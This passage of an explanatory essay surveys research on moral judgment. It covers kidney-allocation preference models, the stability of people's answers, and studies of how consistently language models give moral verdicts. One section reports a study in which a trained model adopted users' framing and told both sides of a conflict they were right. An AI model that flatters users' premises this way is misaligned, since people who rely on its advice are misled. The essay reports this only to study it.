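The next step is to find out how much each feature counts. People seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much they matter, so the researchers ask participants to choose between patients whose features conflict. For example, one patient would gain more years of life, while the other has more children to look after. On the team's website, participants could also toss a coin. The researchers then use machine learning to look for the model that best predicts each person's choices, training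 it on some of the answers and testing it on others.

A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the later repeat studies also used. It gives each feature *f* a weight *β* and adds up the weighted differences between patients A and B:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ *β_f* (*A_f* − *B_f*)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A. Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent. If A would gain ten more years than B but B has two more dependents, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, and the model predicts an even chance. If A would gain twenty more years instead, the sum is 1 and the chance of choosing A rises to 73%. In real judgments, the weight of one feature may depend on another. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that many people see having five children as a reason to give a patient the kidney, but perhaps not if the patient was convicted of child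 abuse.

### Checking the corrections

Up to this point, the model predicts what people say, and anyone can check it against answers that were not used to train it. The corrections are supposed to make it predict what people would say without ignorance, confusion or bias, and each correction needs its own check.

To reduce bias, the researchers leave race and other features on the irrelevant list out of the patients' descriptions and out of the model. Other features, such as a postal code, can still stand in for them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore suggest comparing how often a black patient and a white patient would get the kidney, other features being equal. But a model that doesn't use race has to treat two patients the same if they are alike in every feature it does use. The comparison can detect a difference only if the researcher lets the suspected stand-in vary, so someone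 has to decide which features are suspect. Some patients have spent longer on the waiting list because better doctors diagnosed them earlier, even though waiting time looks like a legitimate feature and almost everyone in the surveys accepted it. Whether to hold waiting time equal is therefore partly a moral question, which the researchers can't resolve from the data alone.

Ignorance is easier to correct for. Researchers can give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices shift. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg conclude that if people change their answers after learning a fact they regard as relevant, the informed judgment is better, or at least closer to their real values. To check the correction, a researcher could ask new people for their uninformed answers, have the model predict their informed ones, then inform them and compare their new answers with the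 predictions. The study would need a second group that answers twice without receiving information in between, because some people change their answers anyway.

To detect confusion, the researchers would vary the number of features they show. A participant might give drinking a lot of weight when patients differ in nine features but little when they differ in three. Perhaps the extra features confused her, or perhaps one of them gave her a reason to care more about drinking. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit it may be hard to tell which. A researcher could let her go through the nine features again with a pencil and plenty of time, and see whether the extra weight disappears.

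The order and wording of questions also influence people's answers, and the proposal is to predict what someone would say after seeing both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers cannot measure such effects accurately just by giving each version to a different group. If one wording moved a tenth of people towards patient A and another tenth towards patient B, the two groups would give the same average answer, which would hide the effect. Researchers therefore need the same people to judge both versions. This would also be the natural check on a model's correction, although people who notice the repeated question may try to look consistent.

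Even if every correction passed its own check, the combined prediction could be wrong, because the corrections can work against one another. For example, telling people more about the patients reduces their ignorance but can also confuse them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their experimental suggestions rough and had not tested all of them.

### How often people change their answers

The proposal depends on people having reasonably stable judgments for a model to learn, but most surveys ask each question only once. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, 6–8 days apart. In these dilemmas, someone can save several people by sacrificing others. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 8% and 20% of those participants changed their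 minds about whether the person should make the sacrifice.

Boerstler and colleagues tested how stable people's judgments about kidney allocation are. Over two weeks, participants took part in up to ten sessions, and in each they chose between the patients in 60 fictional pairs. Six pairs appeared in every session, three designed to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. To make the repeats harder to notice, the researchers changed the order of the patients' features and which patient was on the left. They ran two studies. Each patient had four features in the first and five in the second, which also showed each repeated pair twice per session. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second through an online platform, and analysed the 19 and 52 who had given at least 300 answers.

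When the answer was obvious, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, they did so 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time. Only one pair in the first study turned out to be controversial, and people made their usual choice on it 89.7% of the time. So about 10–15% of answers to controversial pairs differed from the person's usual choice, though the paper's abstract gives the range as 10–18%. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

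Mis-clicks probably explain little of this. In the second study, a window prompted participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. For each controversial pair, participants took a median of 8 seconds to give an answer that departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds to give one that matched it.

The number of features on which the patients differed explained little about how often people changed their answers. In one of the obvious pairs the patients differed on all five features, and people still made their usual choice 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when the decision was close. The gap between the two patients' total scores, calculated from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's answers, had a correlation of 0.43 with the stability of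 those answers. For the proposal to correct confusion, this suggests that showing fewer features may not help much when the decision is close.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. The average agreement for one type of model, a random forest, was as follows:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
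|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people, all their sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| A fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

People seem to agree with themselves only about six points more than they agree with others. But the comparisons between people used models trained on all of each person's sessions, while the comparisons within a person used models trained on single sessions. The single-session models had much less data and were noisier, so the real gap is probably larger. The bottom row shows the effect of this noise. The researchers generated answers from a rule that never changed, and models fitted to different sessions of those answers still disagreed about 12% of the time.

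### Predicting a person better than their earlier answers do

Unstable answers make a model harder to train, but they also make it possible for a model to outperform the person who trained it. Suppose that Anna answers 1,000 kidney questions and answers them again a month later, and that 15% of her answers change. Suppose also that she has a settled view on every question, and that each answer has the same small chance *e* of departing from it, independently of her other answers and whichever patient she favours. Her two answers to a question differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so

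2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.15, which gives *e* = (1 − √0.70) / 2 ≈ 0.08.

The 1,000 questions then divide like this:

| First answer | Later answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Settled view | Settled view | 843 |
| Settled view | Slip | 75 |
| Slip | Settled view | 75 |
| Slip | Slip | 7 |

Anna's first answer matches her later one on 850 of the 1,000 questions, shown in the top and bottom rows. A perfect model of her settled view matches her later answer on the 918 questions where that answer isn't a slip. So the model can predict 92% of her later answers, while her own first answers predict 85%.

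If Anna's settled views favour the patient on the left as often as the one on the right, her two sets of answers correlate at 0.70, and each set correlates with her settled views at √0.70, or about 0.84. That square root is the limit that reliability sets on validity, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same rule to estimate how well any model could match people's judgments of images.

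This tests whether a model does better than the person. The standard is Anna's own later answers, which she gives without seeing the model's predictions, so nobody has to decide who has good moral judgment. Her earlier answers are a strong baseline, since she ought to know her own views best. A model can predict her later answers better than they do by pooling hundreds of her choices. If she favours the patient with more dependents in nearly every close case but not on one tired evening, the model will probably follow her usual pattern, which could help the surgeon deciding at 3 a.m.

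Like any retest, this one measures only occasion noise, which Anna could reduce without a model. If she answered each question three times and took the majority, the result would match a fourth answer about 90% of the time. A model that scored 88% would predict that fourth answer better than any single earlier answer of hers, but worse than the majority of three.

The figure of about 14% from the controversial kidney pairs is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual choice. It corresponds to *e*, so it can't replace the 15% here, which is the share of answers that switch. If everyone departed from their usual choice 14% of the time, two answers from the same person would differ about 24% of the time. Because some people never changed and others changed a lot, the average is closer to 20%. On those pairs, a model that always predicted a person's usual choice would be right about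 86% of the time, while predicting from a single earlier answer would be right about 80% of the time. The 86% is slightly too high, because the usual choice is partly worked out from the answers being predicted.

Neither this study nor its larger successor tests whether a model predicts a person's later answers better than the person's first answers do. The researchers measured stability on six repeated pairs and the accuracy of their models mostly on other pairs, so the two results can't be compared directly. A researcher could run the test by keeping the repeated pairs out of training and scoring the model's predictions and the person's first answers against the same later answers.

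### When the comparison misleads

The 92% figure depends on slips being equally likely on every question. Suppose Anna has no view on 30% of the questions and picks at random each time, but never changes her answer to the rest. She still switches 15% of her answers. Because random picks are unpredictable, even a perfect model matches only 85% of her later answers, the same share as her first answers do. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days while following the same rule. The link between close decisions and changed answers suggests that real people fall between these two cases. Letting participants toss a coin, as the original website did, would help researchers identify the questions on which participants have no view.

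Learning causes a different problem. Suppose Anna never slips, but between the two rounds she comes to think that past drinking shouldn't count against a patient, and this changes 15% of her answers. A perfect model of her earlier view matches 85% of her later answers, no better than her first answers do. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to capture her earlier view. Training a new model on both rounds wouldn't help, because the model would describe a compromise between her two views that she held in neither round.

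A third round of questions can help to separate learning from slips. On questions where her first two answers differ, her third will match each equally often if the differences are independent slips, but will usually match the second if she has learned something. This shows whether a change lasted, but not whether it was an improvement, since a new prejudice can last as long as a new insight.

If people remember their earlier answers, the comparison is biased against the model. Suppose Anna repeats her first answer from memory for half of the questions and thinks afresh about the other half. If 15% of her answers switch, then 30% of the fresh ones do, so the chance of a slip must be about 18%. A perfect model of her settled view would match only 82% of her later answers, while her first answers would match 85%. Anna would appear to beat the perfect model because she had repeated her slips.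 Shuffling the features and mixing the repeated pairs in with many others makes recall less likely. But in the second kidney study a participant could see the same pair twenty times, and some participants may well have recognised it.

The test cannot detect an influence that is present on both occasions. If the wording of a question pushes Anna towards the same patient each time, or she always does the survey late at night, her answers will agree and the influence will look like part of her settled view.

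### Changed answers and changed rules

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed up the kidney studies with a much larger sample. Of the 1,410 participants, it analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, 6–20% of answers to a repeated pair departed from the person's usual choice, and the figure was higher when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

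The researchers distinguished changes in a person's answers from changes in the rule behind them. To estimate the rule, they fitted a model to each session's answers and had it predict choices for 10,000 random pairs. They then compared the predictions from different sessions, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

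If two sessions' models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The researchers divided the participants at the median on each kind of stability, which produced four groups:

| | More stable rule | Less stable rule |
|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people in the bottom left changed their answers but kept roughly the same rule. They tended to consider many features, so many of their decisions may have been close. The 153 in the bottom right changed both, and the weights in their fitted models shifted considerably between sessions. This doesn't prove that they changed their minds, because each model is fitted to only 60 answers, so random slips can also change the fitted rule. In the earlier study, even a rule that never changed produced models that disagreed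 about 12% of the time. The two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65), as one would expect if noise in the answers were causing much of the apparent change in the rules.

Both kinds of instability were associated with worse predictions. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model, trained on some of one person's answers and tested on other answers from that person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The difference was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, trained on everyone's answers together. But GPT-2 made more errors than the networks trained on individuals in every group.

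The best evidence that independent slips don't explain all the changed answers comes from the order of the sessions. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session's answers and tested it on later ones. Independent slips would reduce the model's accuracy by the same amount the next day as a week later. But for the least stable group, the model made more errors on sessions further from the one it was trained on. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just missed significance for the second (*p* = 0.06). It was small, at a few percentage points over the remaining sessions.

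Some people's way of choosing probably changed during the study, but their moral views may not have. The two groups with more stable answers relied on fewer features as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, or may have worked out what they really cared about. If they were tired, a model should follow their early answers, and judging models only by how well they predict the latest answers would reward a model for learning the effects of fatigue. If they had worked out what they cared about, a model should follow their later answers.

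Some evidence from other moral judgments counts against learning as the explanation for changed answers. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments about sacrificial dilemmas with answers to two questionnaires about moral values, and found that changes of mind about reasons did not easily explain why judgments changed. The kidney study can't show whether its own participants learned, because the researchers asked only those who finished all five sessions how they had decided, and only at the end. The replies therefore don't show when or why a participant's rule changed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and that future studies should also collect people's reasons.

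Individual instability matters less for a group average, because independent slips partly cancel. Boerstler and colleagues worry that slips might still make a narrow majority uncertain, as in a pair where participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time. If slips are symmetric, however, they pull a majority towards 50% but can't reverse it. The settled majority for A would then have been about 54%. A bigger reason to doubt that majority is that the study had only 52 participants, so the result could depend on who happened to take part.

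### Reflection before labelling

Another response to instability is to help people work out their views before anyone records them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system in which the language model GPT-3.5 discusses a few examples with a participant. It guesses which features the participant is relying on, suggests others and asks why they do or don't matter. A language model then uses the whole conversation to predict the participant's judgments in new cases.

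In one of their studies, nine participants judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, harming different people or animals. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the model's predictions on 20 of them. The model was right 65% of the time, compared with 53% for a model that received the participant's explanations of the examples but not the reflective conversation. The estimated gain was 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 (*p* = 0.05).

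A gain of that size is promising, but it comes from only nine people and may not hold up, and 53% is barely better than guessing between two options. A small conventional neural network reached 79%, although it was trained on 30 of each participant's labels and the reflective system learned from only six examples. A conversation may be worthwhile for someone who can't label dozens of cases, but it wasn't the most accurate way to predict these participants' answers.

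The result also doesn't show that reflection made anyone's judgments more stable. The researchers tested both models on labels that participants gave after the conversation, and nobody labelled the same scenarios again a week later. The reflective model may have done better because it had more text about each person. Only one of the nine participants changed their view enough during the conversation to go through the examples again. To test whether reflection reduces instability, researchers could randomly assign half of a larger group to have the conversation, ask everyone to label the same scenarios twice, and compare how often the two groups change their answers.

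Even a fall in that rate could result from the system's influence on people's judgments. In a companion study, 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully, and the reflective model again did better, with 68% against 59%. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. If people adopt a rule the system suggested and apply it consistently, the model will predict them well, but partly because the system influenced them. To measure that influence, a researcher would need a group that had reflected without the system's suggestions.

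## Language models trained to give consistent moral verdicts

To test how stable a person's moral judgments are, a researcher has to wait a week or so and hope the person has forgotten the questions. A language model remembers nothing between fresh conversations, so the researcher can give it the same case a thousand times in an afternoon. People departed from their usual choice in 10–15% of answers to the controversial kidney pairs. A model that never did so would be more consistent but not necessarily better at moral judgment, since a model that condemned every act would also give the same verdict every time.

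Developers can also raise or lower repeat agreement with a setting called temperature. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, and the temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. Suppose the model has to answer "wrong" or "acceptable" in one word, and at temperature 1 the probability of "wrong" is *p*. At temperature *T* it becomes

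*p_T* = *p*^(1/*T*) / [*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)]

and two draws agree with probability *p_T*² + (1 − *p_T*)². If *p* is 60%, the results are:

| Temperature | Chance of "wrong" | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 97% |

The model and its slight leaning towards "wrong" are the same in every row. A researcher who saw only the answers sampled at a temperature of 0.1 would mistake that leaning for a firm conviction.

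### Four ways to ask again

Researchers can make the test harder by changing something that should not affect the verdict. With the parent who leaves a ten-year-old at home, they have four options:

| Change | Example | What a different verdict may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt | The same text again | The random draw |
| Reorder the options | "Acceptable or wrong?" becomes "Wrong or acceptable?" | The position of an answer |
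| Reword the case | "Left her son alone" becomes "left her son by himself" | The choice of words |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Tuesday becomes Thursday | A fact that should carry no weight |

A model that always picks the first option passes the repetition test but fails when researchers reverse the options. A model that condemns everything passes all four tests, so researchers also need to test changes that should alter the verdict.

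*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios as little as possible while substantially changing their meaning. One scenario originally described a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and the changed version described a person who pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average morality rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81. A researcher who mistook the second version for a paraphrase of the first would have judged the model consistent.

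### A model rewarded for its own arguments

Training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They started with a small model, Gemma-4 4B, and took their training dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted the dilemmas and wrote the two competing duties in each as logical formulas. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed.

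During training, the model received each dilemma with an instruction to argue from one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It wrote eight answers and then acted as the judge, comparing every answer with every other. That makes 28 pairs, and it judged each pair in both orders. If it preferred a different answer when the order changed, the researchers scored a tie. They estimated a strength *s* for each answer with a formula that allows for ties:

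P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*sᵢ*) / [e^(*sᵢ*) + *ν* e^(*sⱼ*)], where *ν* > 1

If *ν* were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie in the remaining 20%. Without telling the model which verdicts were right, the training made it more likely to produce answers that scored above the average of the other seven, after a penalty for length, and less likely to produce those that scored below it.

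The model judged arguments reasonably well. The researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments and looked at the pairs where it preferred the same argument regardless of order. It agreed with human raters on 78.5% of these pairs, and on 93.3% of those where the raters' preference was strongest. The training should have worked if arguing well leads to judging well.

The researchers compared the model before and after training on cases from outside the novels:

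| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row comes from 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, where training more than halved the flips. The next two rows come from 1,391 posts by people seeking everyday advice. To see whether the model sides with whoever is speaking, the researchers gave it each conflict twice, once from each party's point of view. Before and after training, the model told both parties they were in the right in nearly half of the conflicts.

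The framing check tests whether a reply accepts an assumption built into the user's question. For example, someone who asks how to get a lazy sister to move out assumes that she is lazy. The model scored its own replies, so the researchers had a larger model from the same family score them again. The larger model judged that far more replies accepted the assumption, 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, so only the direction of the change is reasonably certain. In the last row, the model chose among five possible morals for each of 709 fables, and its accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8).

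De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the trained model "decisive but pliable". It became more decisive, giving hedged or indirect advice in 6.2% of its replies to the posts, down from 25.5%, and using "must" and "should" more often in its arguments. It was pliable because it reached these firmer verdicts from whatever premises the user supplied. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to use is the one already in the prompt. They did not test whether the two tendencies grow together during training.

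A separate experiment fits their explanation. Instead of training the original model, they put four worked examples in its prompt. Examples chosen to counter its faults cut the reversal flips to 2.1% and how often it sided with both narrators to 26.8%. But they raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Even randomly chosen examples cut the flips to 4.3%, while acceptance of the framing rose to 81.4%. A company could therefore get its model to pass an order-reversal test in minutes, but might make it a worse adviser by doing so.

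Some of the checks measure moral judgment better than others. The fable test's answer key records the accepted lesson of each story, so a lower score may reflect poorer reading. Siding with both narrators is usually a contradiction, unless nobody was at fault, so that check could also be called a consistency test in which the narrator changes. Training made the model more consistent when the order changed, but left it about as inconsistent when the narrator changed. The flips it removed were also easier to fix, because a user can ask in both orders and notice any disagreement, whereas repeating the same narrator's question does not correct a bias towards that narrator.

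The researchers trained only one size of model, and each version of it only once. Two variants of the training, one that used invented dilemmas and one that also rewarded the model's hidden reasoning, reduced flips about as much as the main training and produced models that sided with narrators more often.

### Rewording everyday conflicts

Larger models also change their verdicts when the wording of a conflict changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote the posts, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault. The researchers counted a flip when a model's verdict on a rewritten post differed from its most common verdict in three runs on the original.

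Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Added cues about blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", flipped 10.8%. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3%, and retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva understate the effect of the small edits. They treat it as mostly noise because the models' verdicts varied between runs in 4–13% of cases even without the edits. But that figure counts a case if any of the three runs differed, whereas a flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of the three, which random variation would cause less often. For GPT-4.1, the small edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts, even though its three runs differed in only 3.9% of cases.

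One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. They may have overreacted to a phrase, or the man may be a little more at fault if he has stopped asking whether he was wrong.

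The instructions affected the verdicts as much as the story did. On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the separate message that developers use to configure a model changed 22.5%. When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models reply freely, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, as classified by another model. Anyone who reports a model's moral verdict therefore also has to report how they asked for it.

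Repeating the same question is still an easy way to find fragile cases. The cases on which a model gave different verdicts when asked again were also the ones where rewording was most likely to change the verdict.

### With and without extended reasoning

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios with this feature on and with it off or at its minimum. The majority verdict over three samples changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The ethical theory the models named as their reason changed more often, in 9–19% of scenarios.

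The models also gave the same verdict on both wordings of a case at least 90% of the time, but Madur tested only ten such pairs, so the difference between 90% and 100% is a single pair. He wrote the scenarios himself, and many are versions of famous thought experiments that were probably in the models' training data. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models, reasoning brought their verdicts somewhat closer together, but the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. Even a clear result would have shown only that the models agreed, and they may agree because they learned the same mistakes from similar texts.

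Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found less consistency on everyday conflicts from Reddit. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the instructions changed, not much below the 22–28% for ordinary models. The two studies are compatible, since Madur counted changes between two possible verdicts on mostly familiar cases, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed five verdicts on messy ones.

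### Who decides which details are irrelevant?

A changed verdict is a mistake only if the change to the case should have made no difference. Madur varied people's race and religion in some scenarios, but also their age and criminal history, and counted any difference in verdict as an inconsistency. Participants in the kidney surveys disagreed about whether a criminal record should matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) goes further by adding details that many people would call relevant, such as that breaking a rule would prevent greater loss of life. It also tests whether models excuse people who break a rule to protect someone close to them, and calls this a "partiality bias". That term implies that such favouritism is wrong, which is disputed.

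Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that picking out the relevant details is itself a moral skill. They had 586 people compare answers to twelve new cases in which the important facts were mixed with unimportant ones. Three of the six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, did significantly worse than members of the public at identifying what mattered. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with the human answers. However, the researchers had chosen the best human answer to each case, so the models were compared with better than average human answers.

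A larger study by some of the same researchers was more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting material. They converted each list into numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the two lists were. Average similarity was 0.80–0.86, compared with 0.57–0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. Similarity is a weak test, since a list could lose the one fact that decides a case and still resemble the original. The researchers also point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would score perfectly.

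A partial remedy is to have people approve the changes before anyone sees the model's verdicts. In the study of 1,000 cases, two experts checked a sample of the added details and agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant. Two reviewers judged that all 100 rewritten Reddit posts they checked preserved the core conflict, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a new point of view can subtly alter who seems responsible or what people seem to have intended.

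Two reviewers from the same field may share their moral assumptions. A stronger version would recruit a panel of people who disagree about morality, have them sort the proposed changes, and keep only the changes that everyone calls irrelevant. A flip would then be a mistake by every panelist's standards. But the panel would keep the change from Tuesday to Thursday and discard the more interesting ones. Its members could also share a blind spot. If they all thought a wife's consent irrelevant to what her husband may do, they would mark down a model for treating it as relevant.

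### What a contradiction proves

A modest argument for coherence in ethics is that if a model calls an act wrong in one version of a case and acceptable in another, and the versions don't differ in any way that matters, at least one verdict is mistaken. We can know this without knowing which verdict is wrong.

The argument even puts a number on the errors. Suppose every case has one right answer out of two, and a model's verdicts differ between two versions in a fraction *f* of cases. Each of those cases contains exactly one error. The remaining cases contain either no errors or two, so

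*f*/2 ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − *f*/2

In the DeepMind study, the model's verdicts flipped 14.3% of the time before training, which would put its error rate between about 7% and 93%. After training they flipped 6.6% of the time, which would put it between about 3% and 97%. Training removed some contradictions but widened the range of possible error rates at both ends, because a more consistent model can be consistently right or wrong in more cases.

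Coherence is weak evidence that a set of moral verdicts is right if the model giving them was trained to be consistent. Three strangers who separately report the same number plate are probably right, because independent mistakes would rarely match. But a model's verdicts all come from the same training, and if that training rewarded consistency, they would tend to agree whether or not they were right. Different moral systems can also be equally coherent, since a strict egoist and a strict utilitarian may each avoid every contradiction and still disagree widely.

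Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, questions whether moral truths form one coherent system. He says optimism about language models often rests on the assumption that truths are consistent and support one another by inference. If so, a model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. Queloz argues that normative domains, which concern what people ought to do or value, lack this structure because values are plural, incompatible (people cannot realise them all together) and incommensurable (no common scale measures one against another).

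If Queloz is right, a model that fitted all its verdicts into one system might do so by ignoring a value. Someone torn between keeping a promise and helping a sister may have a real duty to do each, and a model that always ranked promises first would make morality seem more orderly than it is. Two duties that can't both be fulfilled produce a logical contradiction only under further assumptions, such as that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that no one has a duty to do the impossible. A philosopher who believes in real moral conflicts can reject one of these assumptions.

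The objection is much weaker against the simplest tests. Reversing the order of the options adds no new value to the case, so a plurality of values can't justify a different verdict. At most, it can explain why a model forced to choose picks the promise once and the sister the next time, if neither choice is better. Researchers can allow for this by adding the answer "either is acceptable" and checking whether the model gives it both times. They also need to check that the model doesn't overuse that answer. The DeepMind team's original model called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve when its prompt included the four chosen examples, and only 5 when it didn't.

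The degree of coherence to demand beyond that may depend on what the verdicts are for. In another paper, Queloz (2025) identifies five reasons for demanding systematic thought and argues that they determine how systematic AI models need to be, and when. A hospital that allocates kidneys owes its patients a rule that treats like cases alike, even if the rule simplifies the values behind it, while a person deciding whether to break a promise to a friend needs such a rule less.

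## Language models that predict the average social judgment better than individuals do

A model can give the same verdict every time and still judge differently from any person, so researchers also compare its answers with a group's. In the simplest version of this test, the group doesn't deliberate or receive any information. The researchers average people's ratings and check whether the model or an individual comes closer to the average.

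### 555 people and four models

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues ran this test on everyday manners in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025). Their 555 scenarios combine 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview. In a January 2023 survey, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

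In May 2025 the team gave each scenario to GPT-4.5, a leading model at the time, and asked it to estimate the average rating that people from the United States would give. They asked five times and averaged the answers. They scored the model and the participants by their average miss, which is how far their answers were from the group's average rating, ignoring direction. GPT-4.5 missed by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants. In August the team repeated the test with three newer models:

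| Model | Average miss | Average miss when rounded | Share of people beaten | Share of people beaten when rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded figures are the fairer comparison, because people could answer only in whole numbers and the models could use decimals. The paper's abstract gives GPT-4.5's unrounded figure, 100%, but rounded figures for the other models. After rounding, GPT-4.5 still predicted the average judgment better than all but two of the 555 people, which is almost as impressive.

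Some of the misses were large. The table shows how far each model was above or below people's average rating in five of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong:

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
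| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took reading in church to mean reading hymns or scripture, while most of the models treated it as a distraction from the service. They also suggest that mumbling usually sounds rude but is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. They acknowledge that these explanations are guesses.

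The models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. A little of this correlation comes from scoring every model against the same survey average, which is typically off by about 0.3 points because only about 40 people rated each scenario. By a rough calculation, that shared error would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

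### A forecast against an opinion

The model had to predict the average rating, while each participant gave their own. A participant who sees nothing wrong with chewing gum in class will rate it 8 and miss the average by several points, even if they know that most people disapprove.

Even if everyone understood the norms perfectly, such differences of opinion would produce a large gap. When ratings follow a bell curve around the average,

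average miss = √(2/π) × standard deviation ≈ 0.8 × standard deviation.

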